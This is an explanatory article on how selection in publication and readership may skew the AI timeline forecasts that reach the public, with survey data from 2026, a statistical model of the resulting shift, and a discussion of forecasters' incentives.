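# Selection effects in published AI timeline forecasts

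## What a published AI timeline is and where the dates stand

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Most of the interest is in transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies and research funders plan around these forecasts. As of late 2026, the forecast dates range from 2027 to the end of the century.

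Only some forecasts reach the public. Someone has to ask a person for their view, or that person has to decide to write about it, and then people have to read the forecast. The dates that reach the public may not resemble what informed people as a whole believe.

### What a forecast contains

A full forecast names an event and spreads probability over the years in which it might happen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) contains three such forecasts, by members of the AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress. Each forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. For the same probabilities, Brendan Halstead's dates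 were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. All three assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecaster's median date is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival, and it is usually the only number others repeat. The date reported for a group is usually the median of its members' median dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, so a reader who sees only the medians will think the two men nearly agree. These distributions are also skewed toward later dates, because arrival cannot come before today but could be decades away, so the most likely year is usually earlier than the median.

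### The events that forecasters date

"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can refer to several different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes eight definitions in use and sorts the events being forecast into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; then people use it widely; then it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. One forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

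The milestones that matter most for the current dates, roughly from the least to the most demanding, are these:

- **Automated Coder**, as above.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this at roughly the point where a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
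- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.
- **AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense.** The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions. Its definition, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
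- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI).** In the surveys of AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, this is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Physical tasks count.
- **Full automation of labour**, when every occupation could run without people.

Surveys can use the same label for different events. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used "HLMI" for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than being able to do every task. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach that older definition to AI Impacts' results, so even specialists can confuse the two.

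### The forms of publication

The loosest form is the statement, a forecast that somebody volunteers in an interview, essay, talk or company document. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is an example. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define what would count as the prediction coming true before putting the chance at around 6%. Statements rarely come with a probability, so readers often cannot tell whether the year given is a median, a most likely year or an outer limit.

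In a survey, many people answer the same question on the same terms. AI Impacts has run the largest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and announced the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Long reports use a model to argue for a date. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) compared available computing power with estimates of what the brain uses and arrived at a median of about 2050. The AI Futures Project also maintains a forecasting model, and its revisions move the dates both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

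A scenario describes one future in detail, and its date may be a most likely year rather than a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline in *AI 2027*, the best-known example, was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved somewhat later by the time they published. The whole team accepted that the chosen year was among the most likely. Because these distributions are skewed toward later years, a story set in the most likely year will tend to have an earlier date than its authors' medians, even when no one intends to mislead.

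Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of anyone who takes part. An administrator must eventually be able to settle each question, so the platforms replace "AGI" with a list of checkable feats. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower definition probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

### The dates in late 2026

Three of the rows below come from press accounts of two surveys. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey round. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Playtech, covers a small poll of researchers by the publication Cybernews. The mid-2028 entry comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper that extrapolates recent trends and calls the result tentative.

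| Forecast | Who gave it | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | The same | TED-AI | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | The paper's authors | Automation of months-long AI research projects | Recent trends continue | Mid-2028 |
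| Cybernews poll, October 2026, in Playtech | 103 researchers with AI papers or preprints | AI at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | None given | Middle answer: in three to five years; 22.3% say it exists already |
| Metaculus, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | Users of the platform | General AI by the platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | None given | About 2033 |
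| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio | 1,580 researchers who published at leading AI venues | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) | 2042 |
| The same | The same survey | Full automation of labour | The same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts and superforecasters | AGI as the institute defines it | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

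The conditions affect the dates. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only for worlds where that happens. In those worlds, the experts give a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. A headline of "2050" is therefore about seven years earlier than the panel's unconditional median. The AI Futures dates leave out the worlds in which governments or companies decide to slow down.

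The newest large survey may also be out of date. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The HLMI median had moved from 2047 to 2042 between the 2023 round and that one, so respondents' forecasts may have shifted by years again since they answered. The AI Futures dates are recent, but they rely heavily on one new piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one his group now infers. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the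 conclusion.

The forecasts in the table differ partly for reasons other than disagreement about dates. The clearest example is the AI Impacts survey, where HLMI and full automation of labour are 56 years apart, compared with 23 years between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the institute's 2050. The two survey dates should be close, since it seems that machines that do every task better and more cheaply could fill every occupation. AI Impacts' researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but suspect that definitions and question wording explain some of it. Definitions also matter for the early end of the table, where Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the Cybernews poll answer that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing disagreement over what the term means.

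Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The three August forecasts for the Automated Coder support this.

None of the rows dates transformative AI itself. The closest question to the institute's panel was about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts on average put 35% on the top two levels, the lower of which includes agriculture. By the arithmetic above, they give only about a 20% chance that AGI, on the institute's strict definition, will have arrived by 2039. Many of them seem to expect AI to have that much impact before it meets that definition.

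### Misrepresenting opinion and being wrong

A selection effect here is a difference between the forecasts people hold and the forecasts the public can see, which arises because some forecasts are more likely than others to become visible. The same thing happens with product reviews. Suppose 90 of 100 buyers like a kettle and 10 hate it. If a tenth of the happy buyers and half of the unhappy ones write reviews, the kettle gets nine good reviews and five bad ones. Even though every reviewer is honest, more than a third of the reviews are bad, while only a tenth of the buyers hated the kettle.

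Selection can also bias the evidence a forecast relies on. METR measured how much AI tools speed up programmers and found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. It believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound when choosing an input for his August forecast, and used 2 as his central estimate.

Whether published dates misrepresent what informed people believe is a sampling question that a good enough survey could settle. Those beliefs may themselves be biased, and even a perfect survey would reproduce the bias. Sarma and colleagues mention a suspicion that forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the data behind it are thin, and AI Impacts' successive medians of 45, 37, 24 and 18 years ahead fit it poorly. Whether the dates are right is a third question, which depends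 on what actually happens rather than on anyone's opinion.

Published timelines can misrepresent informed opinion and still be closer to the actual date. Suppose the median forecast among informed people is 2045, but people with earlier dates publish more, so the published median is 2035. If the event happens in 2033, the published median is off by two years and the median of the whole group by twelve. If it happens in 2060, the published median is further off. Proof of a selection effect would show that readers have a false picture of expert opinion, but not which way they should move their own dates.

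Recent evidence gives this possibility some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while the heads of AI companies, whose early dates many readers discount as salesmanship, had overestimated it only slightly. The institute's panel provides a small additional check. In April and May, its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, succeeding 80% of the time. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, with more than seven months left in the year.

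By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, so the direction of the error depends on the period and the measures. Success on near-term measures also doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster's arrival dates will be accurate. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected HLMI before 2030 did make bolder benchmark forecasts, but someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still hold a late date because they believe benchmarks are a poor measure of how much progress is still needed. Forecasters with early dates have had some success predicting short-range progress, but their dates for the large events remain untested.

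### Where selection can enter

A private belief enters the public record of forecasts only if someone asks for it or gives it a platform, the person is willing to speak, readers notice, and a later compiler records it. A series of interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic illustrates several of these steps, though it concerns the danger of AI rather than its date. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews, has released 12 so far, and acknowledges that the sample is not representative. One of the 12 interviewees, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about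 one half. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey was 10%, to a broader question that also covered permanent and severe loss of human power. Someone compiling public estimates from the series could include Irving's number, but nothing from the people who declined or from the ten unreleased interviews.

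## How unequal chances of publication and reading shift the reported dates

Selection distorts the reported dates only if people's chance of making their forecasts public depends on the date they expect. If people who expect early dates and people who expect late ones are equally likely to do so, the public forecasts will resemble those of the whole group, apart from random variation, even if few people publish.

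Statisticians know this kind of distortion from science, where some results stay in a file drawer instead of reaching the journals. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* says that publication bias exists if a study's probability of reaching the literature depends on its results. A timeline forecast's result is its date, so forecasts are subject to the same bias if their dates affect their chances of being published.

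### The model

Let f(t) be the share of forecasters whose median date is year t. Let p(t) be the publication probability, the chance that someone who holds that date states it in public, and let r(t) be the readership weight, the number of readers such a forecast reaches relative to others. Then:

- the share of published forecasts that give year t is f(t)·p(t), divided by the sum of f·p over all years;
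- the share of readings that are of year t is f(t)·p(t)·r(t), divided by the sum of f·p·r over all years.

A reading here is one person reading one forecast. The division makes the shares add up to one, so only the ratios between probabilities matter. If everyone became twice as likely to publish, there would be twice as many published forecasts with the same spread of dates. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses the same formula for scientific results and makes the same point about scale.

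The probability p(t) can vary with the date t even if nobody decides whether to publish because of their date, since it is an average over everyone who holds that date, whatever their reasons for speaking. For example, if staff of AI companies give more interviews because journalists want to hear from them, and also hold earlier dates, then p(t) is higher for early dates. For people who publish repeatedly, the average number of forecasts they publish can replace the probability.

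### An example with 100 forecasters

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 forecasters, 20 have a median date of 2030, 20 of 2040, 40 of 2060 and 20 of 2090. Forecasters with earlier dates are more likely to publish, and their forecasts get more readers.

| Median date | Forecasters | Publication probability | Forecasts published | Relative readership | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
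| 2030 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 2040 | 20 | 20% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2060 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2090 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 17 | | 92.5 |
| Median of the column | 2060 | | 2040 | | 2030 |

The median forecaster expects AI in 2060, but the median of the 17 published forecasts is 2040. About 86% of readings are of a forecast that gives 2030, so the median date read is 2030, even though four out of five forecasters expect AI later than that.

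Someone with a date of 2030 is eight times as likely to publish as someone with a date of 2090, and their forecast gets 20 times as many readers, so their opinion gets 160 times as many readings on average. In this example, unequal readership has a larger effect than unequal publication. If all 100 people published, 69% of readings would still be of a 2030 forecast.

The 17 published forecasts are an average, and with so few, chance as well as selection affects the published median. If each person decides independently whether to publish, the 2030 forecasts will outnumber all the others combined about a third of the time, making the published median 2030. The published median will be as late as the true median only about 2% of the time.

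### How large a shift a given tilt produces

A smooth version of the model gives a rule for the size of the shift. Suppose the dates people hold follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the publication probability falls by a constant percentage with each later year, so that p(t) is proportional to e^(−kt). This can hold only over a limited range of years, because otherwise the probability would exceed one for early enough dates. Leaving out constants, the published distribution is

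f(t)·p(t) ∝ exp[−(t − μ)²/(2σ²) − kt].

Completing the square in the exponent turns this into

exp[−(t − (μ − kσ²))²/(2σ²)],

times a constant that disappears in the rescaling. The result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but its mean is earlier by kσ². The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so the median moves by the same amount.

If σ is 15 years and the publication probability halves with every 20 years of lateness, then k is ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 0.035, and the published dates are 7.8 years too early. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* very roughly estimates a gap of less than a decade between public statements and surveys, which would be consistent with a shift of that size. A shift of 20 years would require the probability to halve about every 7.8 years. The figure 7.8 appears in both cases because the shift multiplied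 by the halving time always equals σ² ln 2, which is about 156 when σ is 15.

With a 20-year halving time, someone whose date is 30 years earlier than average is eight times as likely to publish as someone whose date is 30 years later than average. A tilt that strong seems possible. With a 7.8-year halving time, the ratio is about 200, so even if all the very early forecasters published, only one in 200 of the very late ones would.

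The shift also grows with the square of the spread, so selection has little effect when forecasters nearly agree. Under the 20-year halving time, the shift would be 31 years for a group whose median dates have a standard deviation of 30 years. It would be less than two weeks for a group with a standard deviation of one year, which is about the spread of the three AI Futures forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder.

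If later forecasts also get fewer readers, in proportion to e^(−mt), the rates add and the total shift is (k + m)σ². If the chance of publication and the number of readers each halve for every 20 years later a forecast's date is, together they move the median forecast that people read 15.6 years earlier. The rate for any further step, such as being asked for a forecast, adds in the same way, so several mild selection effects in the same direction can produce a large shift, while effects in opposite directions offset each other.

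People's median dates are probably skewed towards later years, as individual forecasts are, and a strong tilt towards early dates then moves the mean less than it would under a normal distribution. Suppose the medians follow a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail, with a mean of 30 years and again a standard deviation of 15. A 20-year halving time then moves the mean by 6.2 years instead of 7.8, and a 7.8-year halving time moves it by 12 years instead of 20. To move the mean by 20 years, the publication probability would have to halve with every 2.6 years added to the median. Large shifts are therefore harder to get from publication alone than under the normal formula.

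### When both extremes are likelier to appear

People with very late dates might also be unusually likely to publish. Suppose the publication probability rises with distance from the average in either direction, in proportion to e^(c(t−μ)²). Multiplying by the normal distribution leaves the mean and median where they were but increases the variance from σ² to σ²/(1 − 2cσ²). With c = 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 15 years to about 20. (The formula requires c to be less than 1/(2σ²), or about 0.0022 here. Above that, the extremes would swamp everything else.)

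Even a modest preference for unusual views would make readers think experts disagree more than they do. If someone whose forecast is 30 years from the average were about two and a half times as likely to publish as someone in the middle, about 14% of published forecasts would be more than 30 years from the average, compared with under 5% of all forecasts.

The median stays in place only if opinion is symmetrical and neither extreme has an advantage. If the dates people expect have a long late tail, late forecasters are on average further from the middle, and the published median moves later. If early dates also have an advantage, the extra spread makes the shift larger, because the shift depends on the variance. Adding the 20-year halving time to c = 0.001 moves the median by 14 years, compared with 7.8 years from the halving time alone.

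### Why the published dates cannot reveal the selection

A reader who has collected every published forecast knows the product of f and p, but very different opinions can produce the same product. Each of the three populations below publishes eight forecasts of 2030, four of 2040, four of 2060 and one of 2090.

| Median date | Early dates favoured | No selection | Late dates favoured | Forecasts published |
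|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 people at 40% | 80 people at 10% | 80 people at 10% | 8 |
| 2040 | 20 people at 20% | 40 people at 10% | 20 people at 20% | 4 |
| 2060 | 40 people at 10% | 40 people at 10% | 10 people at 40% | 4 |
| 2090 | 20 people at 5% | 10 people at 10% | 2 people at 50% | 1 |
| True median | 2060 | 2040 | 2030 | |

More forecasts of the same kind would not help, because even a thousand times as many would still be consistent with all three. Knowing how many people stayed silent would not help much either. If 17 of 100 forecasters have published, the other 83 could still hold any dates.

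In the normal case above, the shape of the published distribution gives no clue to whether selection has occurred. A population centred on 2050 with a 20-year halving time produces exactly the same bell curve as a population centred on early 2042 with no selection. Andrews and Kasy face a similar problem when they let publication depend on the true size of an effect as well as on the reported estimate. If one divides the publication probability by some function of the true effect and multiplies the distribution of true effects by the same function, the new model fits the data equally well.

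### How statisticians separate the two in science

Methods for detecting publication bias get around this by using information beyond the list of results. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, starts from evidence that researchers and editors favour statistically significant results. He divides p-values (which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) into bands and estimates each band's relative chance of selection together with the mean and variance of the effects. The extra information comes from assumptions about how true effects vary between studies and where selection changes. If results just short of significance are much rarer than those assumptions imply, the model attributes the shortage to selection.

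In an example, Viechtbauer (2020) applies this kind of model to ten studies. Studies without a significant result are estimated to be 2.8% as likely to be selected as those with a significant result in one direction, with a confidence interval from zero to 8.7%. The estimate for significant results in the other direction relies on a single study, and its interval runs from zero to 45%.

Andrews and Kasy make weaker assumptions but need more data. One of their methods uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new subjects. Without selection, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, because both results are draws from the same distribution. If the first combination is ten times as common as the second among published studies, significant results must be ten times as likely to be published as insignificant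 ones. The replication has to be available whatever its result, or it would be subject to selection too.

Andrews and Kasy's other method compares large, precise studies with small, imprecise ones. If the true effects are unrelated to a study's precision, the results of the small studies should look like those of the large studies with more noise added. A shortage of insignificant results among the small studies then shows that publication was selective. Both methods can recover how likely some results are to be published relative to others, but not the absolute probabilities.

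They estimate that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies that found significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as those with insignificant results. In research on deworming and children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, although the data were also consistent with no selection. The size and direction of the selection therefore vary between fields. For comparison, if a forecaster whose predicted date was 30 years earlier than average were 30 times as likely to publish as one whose date was 30 years later than average, the normal formula would give a shift of about 13 years.

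These methods do not carry over easily to timelines. Forecasts have no standard errors and no equivalent of the 5% threshold for significance. A jump in the number of forecasts at 2030 or 2050 could occur because people like round numbers. Asking the same person again doesn't replicate the forecast, because they will probably give much the same date.

A more direct approach is to find f from a survey. In the 100-forecaster example, a survey that everybody answered would show 20 people at 2030 and 40 at 2060. Dividing the published counts by the survey counts gives the publication probabilities: 8/20, 4/20, 4/40 and 1/20. This works only if the survey and the published forecasts concern the same event and come from the same population at about the same time, and if the people who answer the survey aren't a biased sample. Comparing AI Impacts' latest survey with this year's forecasts of AGI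 would mix the effects of selection with changes of mind and differences in definition.

Analysts with too little data to estimate the selection can still test how much it would matter. *Publication Bias in Research Synthesis* proposes choosing a hypothetical pattern of selection in advance and recalculating the result. For the 17 forecasts, this means weighting each one by one divided by its assumed relative publication probability. If that probability halves for every 40 years added to the forecast date, the corrected median remains 2040. If it halves in less than about 27 years, the median jumps to 2060. If late dates have a slight advantage instead, with the probability doubling every 130 years, the median falls to 2030.

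So a small collection of forecasts can yield almost any median, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with those forecasts. A strong correction also depends heavily on the rarest forecasts. With a 20-year halving time, the single published forecast of 2090 gets about a quarter of the total weight.

### What a single report is worth as evidence

Readers deciding whether a new report should change their view of when AI will arrive need to consider how the report reached them.

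Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* explains this with a coin that is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, with equal probability. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

- If the speaker picked the three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
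- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.
- If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three to name, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of heads, because even a coin that favours tails gives three heads or more in 70% of cases.

Under Bayes' rule, a report that argues AI will arrive by 2035 should change a reader's estimate in proportion to how much more likely the report was to appear if that is true than if it is false. If the report would have appeared either way, the estimate should not change.

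In a field with many authors, at least one can easily forecast an early date even if that date is wrong. Suppose 50 people work on timelines independently, and each has a 15% chance of concluding that AI will arrive by 2035 if that is true and a 5% chance if it is false. At least one of them will reach that conclusion in almost every case if it is true, and in 92% of cases if it is false. A reader who started at 30% and learns only that such a report exists should move to about 32%. If the reader had picked one of the 50 in advance and that person reached the same conclusion, the reader should move to 56%, because the conclusion is three times as likely if it is true. This difference holds even if the reasoning in the two reports is identical. So it matters whether a funder chooses the author of a commissioned report before anyone knows what date that author will give.

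One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) applied this reasoning to the quality of arguments. He said there should be more good arguments for the year AI will actually arrive than for other years, so a good argument should change people's estimates a lot. But there will be plenty of "crazy" arguments for every year, so one more should change them very little. He was replying to a defender of Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, who had said that people who start with very little information can reasonably update a lot on even a wild and error-prone argument, as long as it has some connection to reality. The defender agreed with him about arguments that really are crazy, but thought *Biological Anchors* had a moderate chance of being a good general framework. They therefore disagreed about how easily someone could have made an equally good case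 for a different year.

Yudkowsky offered an example of selection towards late dates in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, had run a contest for essays that might change its views, and he said it predictably gave all the prize money to critiques that argued for longer timelines and lower risk. If the direction of the winning essays really was predictable, it was evidence about the judges and very little evidence about AI. But he called the outcome predictable only after it had happened. He also suspected that superforecasters had favoured late dates to suit the funder. Another participant pointed out that they had expected much slower progress than the funder's own staff did. If they had been trying to please the funder, they should have forecast faster progress. The participant thought a simpler explanation was that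 most of the world had underestimated AI progress. As with the 17 forecasts, a run of late dates can come from selection or from sincere belief.

Writers also disagree about how far to discount a one-sided report. *The Bottom Line* contrasts an investigator, whose conclusion depends on the evidence, with an advocate, who writes whatever conclusion the highest bidder paid for. The advocate's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) objects that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case from an advocate is still some evidence. The objection seems right when readers can check the arguments, but it's less persuasive for dates decades away, where an author can often get a different year by changing a few uncertain assumptions.

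A weak argument can be evidence against its own conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models each argument as a data point drawn from a normal distribution, with a listener who allows for the points that the speaker may have left out. If someone with every reason to present the best case for 2030 offers a poor one, the listener can infer that there was no better case and move towards a later date.

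*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument, since a fact remains true even when someone chose it to persuade. If a timelines report contains a measurement of recent progress that readers can verify, the measurement deserves weight even if the author would have argued for an early date regardless. Readers should still ask which other measurements the author could have chosen.

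## Why people with early or late dates speak up or stay silent

Most people who have a view on when AI will arrive never publish it. Those who do usually have a reason, and the reason may depend on the date they expect. In 2015, AI Impacts argued that these reasons mostly favour early dates, and that it knew of no compelling reason for late dates to get more publicity unless they were surprisingly late. People who work on AI have since described several reasons why those who expect early dates might stay silent, including fear of speeding up development and of looking foolish.

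### Unusual views, near events and the year under discussion

People often state a belief because they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although this probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Books and articles also have to interest their readers, and a forecast that matches everyone else's is less interesting. This favours both unusually early and unusually late dates, which widens the spread of published forecasts but doesn't necessarily move their median.

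The dates that seem unusual change over time. When most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, a forecast of 2030 was surprising. By the end of 2025, after a year of much-discussed early forecasts, Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) reported that "bearish" timelines had replaced imminent AGI as the fashionable view. Sceptics have the advantage of saying something more surprising when early dates are in the news, but they lose it once scepticism is fashionable.

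People can also be wrong about how unusual their views are. Someone who expects AI soon and underestimates how many others agree might publish because the date seems surprising, or keep quiet because it seems odd. A survey can measure these mistakes by asking people to guess one another's answers. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, included such guesses in a survey that asked 67 experts about the arrival of computers capable of subjective experience. Asking for similar guesses about transformative AI would show whether people with early dates underestimate how many others share their view.

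AI Impacts also argues that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry about it, and so to talk about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably prefer more alarming books too. This favours early dates only, but the argument depends on worried people speaking up, and some keep quiet instead.

The last argument does not depend on anyone's motives. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The five who expect it later have no reason to bring it up. The median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the five that readers see is about 2025. If the ten had written about 2080 instead, eight would have mentioned AI, and the median of their dates would have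 been about 2040. The published median therefore depends partly on which future years authors write about.

The effect can be large even when opinion clusters around a central date. Suppose forecasters' median dates follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years:

- If everyone is discussing 2050 and only those who expect AI by then mention it, the published median is 2040.
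- If half of those with later dates speak up as well, it is 2045.
- If everyone is discussing 2035 and only those who expect AI by then mention it, the published median is 2029, and it represents just 16% of the forecasters.

People with late dates sometimes speak up by making a reverse prediction, a claim that AI will not have arrived by a given date. The title *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* is an example. But sceptics have to think such a claim is worth making, and they are more likely to when someone else has already predicted AI by that date.

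### What forecasters gain by standing out or conforming

A forecast can also affect its author's income and reputation. Economists have studied this among people who forecast economic growth and company earnings.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who have the same information and agree on the probabilities. Their regular clients monitor accuracy closely, but occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. The forecasters publish different numbers, and the spread of those numbers matches the probabilities they agree on.

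Forecasters who agree on the odds can still gain by publishing different forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters all think outcome A has a 60% chance and outcome B a 40% chance, and those who name the right outcome share a prize. If all ten name A, each can expect 6% of the prize, while the first to switch to B can expect 40%. The switching stops when six name A and four name B, because each then expects 10%. In the data that Laster and colleagues examined, the consensus outperformed nearly every individual, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it. The pattern fitted their prediction that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity depart the furthest.

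The model implies that readers of AI forecasts could see disagreement where there is none. If a hundred forecasters all gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, about ten of them might publish a date of 2030 or earlier, although nobody's median is that early. The median of the hundred published dates would still match the forecasters' shared median.

That changes if being right soon is worth more than being right late. This seems likely, since someone who correctly names 2070 may not live to benefit. Suppose the value of a correct forecast halves for every 20 years of waiting. The number of forecasters who choose each year is then proportional to the year's probability times the value of naming it correctly. The same formula applies when the probability of publication halves every 20 years, so with the same 15-year spread, the published dates are again 7.8 years too early.

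Other forecasters care more about seeming well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare the two incentives. In their model, everyone starts from a shared expectation μ, and each forecaster also receives a private signal s. The honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

h(s) = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν),

where τ and ν measure how precise the signal and the shared expectation are. Good forecasters receive signals close to the truth. Someone whom the audience believes to be honest can therefore look better informed by pretending that their signal was equal to their own best guess.

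Suppose the consensus date is 2060, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and both deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2045. To seem well informed, the forecaster acts as though the private evidence had pointed to 2045 and publishes a date of about 2052, which is closer to the consensus. To win a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster, the same person gives the private evidence more weight than it deserves and publishes a date before 2045, which is further from the consensus.

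Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the audience understands the reputational incentive and stops taking forecasts at face value, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but are less precise than honest ones would be. The studies they cite of real forecasters fit the contest better, because the forecasts tended to be too extreme. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational incentive in a laboratory for *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that people were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. That is mildly reassuring for AI timelines, which are very uncertain.

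Both theories assume that the outcome arrives in time for people to judge the forecaster. People can soon check a forecast of AI by 2027, but someone who says 2070 may retire before anyone can check, unless AI comes early. People who mainly fear being wrong should therefore prefer late dates or silence, and people who mainly want attention should prefer early dates. *AI 2027* received both attention and ridicule. Transformer said that seemingly everyone had read it or seen a tweet about it, then listed it among the year's worst and funniest takes because its authors' own timelines had been longer than its title suggested.

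A forecaster whose own estimate is 2045 but who publishes 2052 is misreporting a belief. This differs from selection, in which forecasters' dates affect whether they publish at all. Readers cannot distinguish the two from published forecasts, and comparing public statements with anonymous answers does not separate them either.

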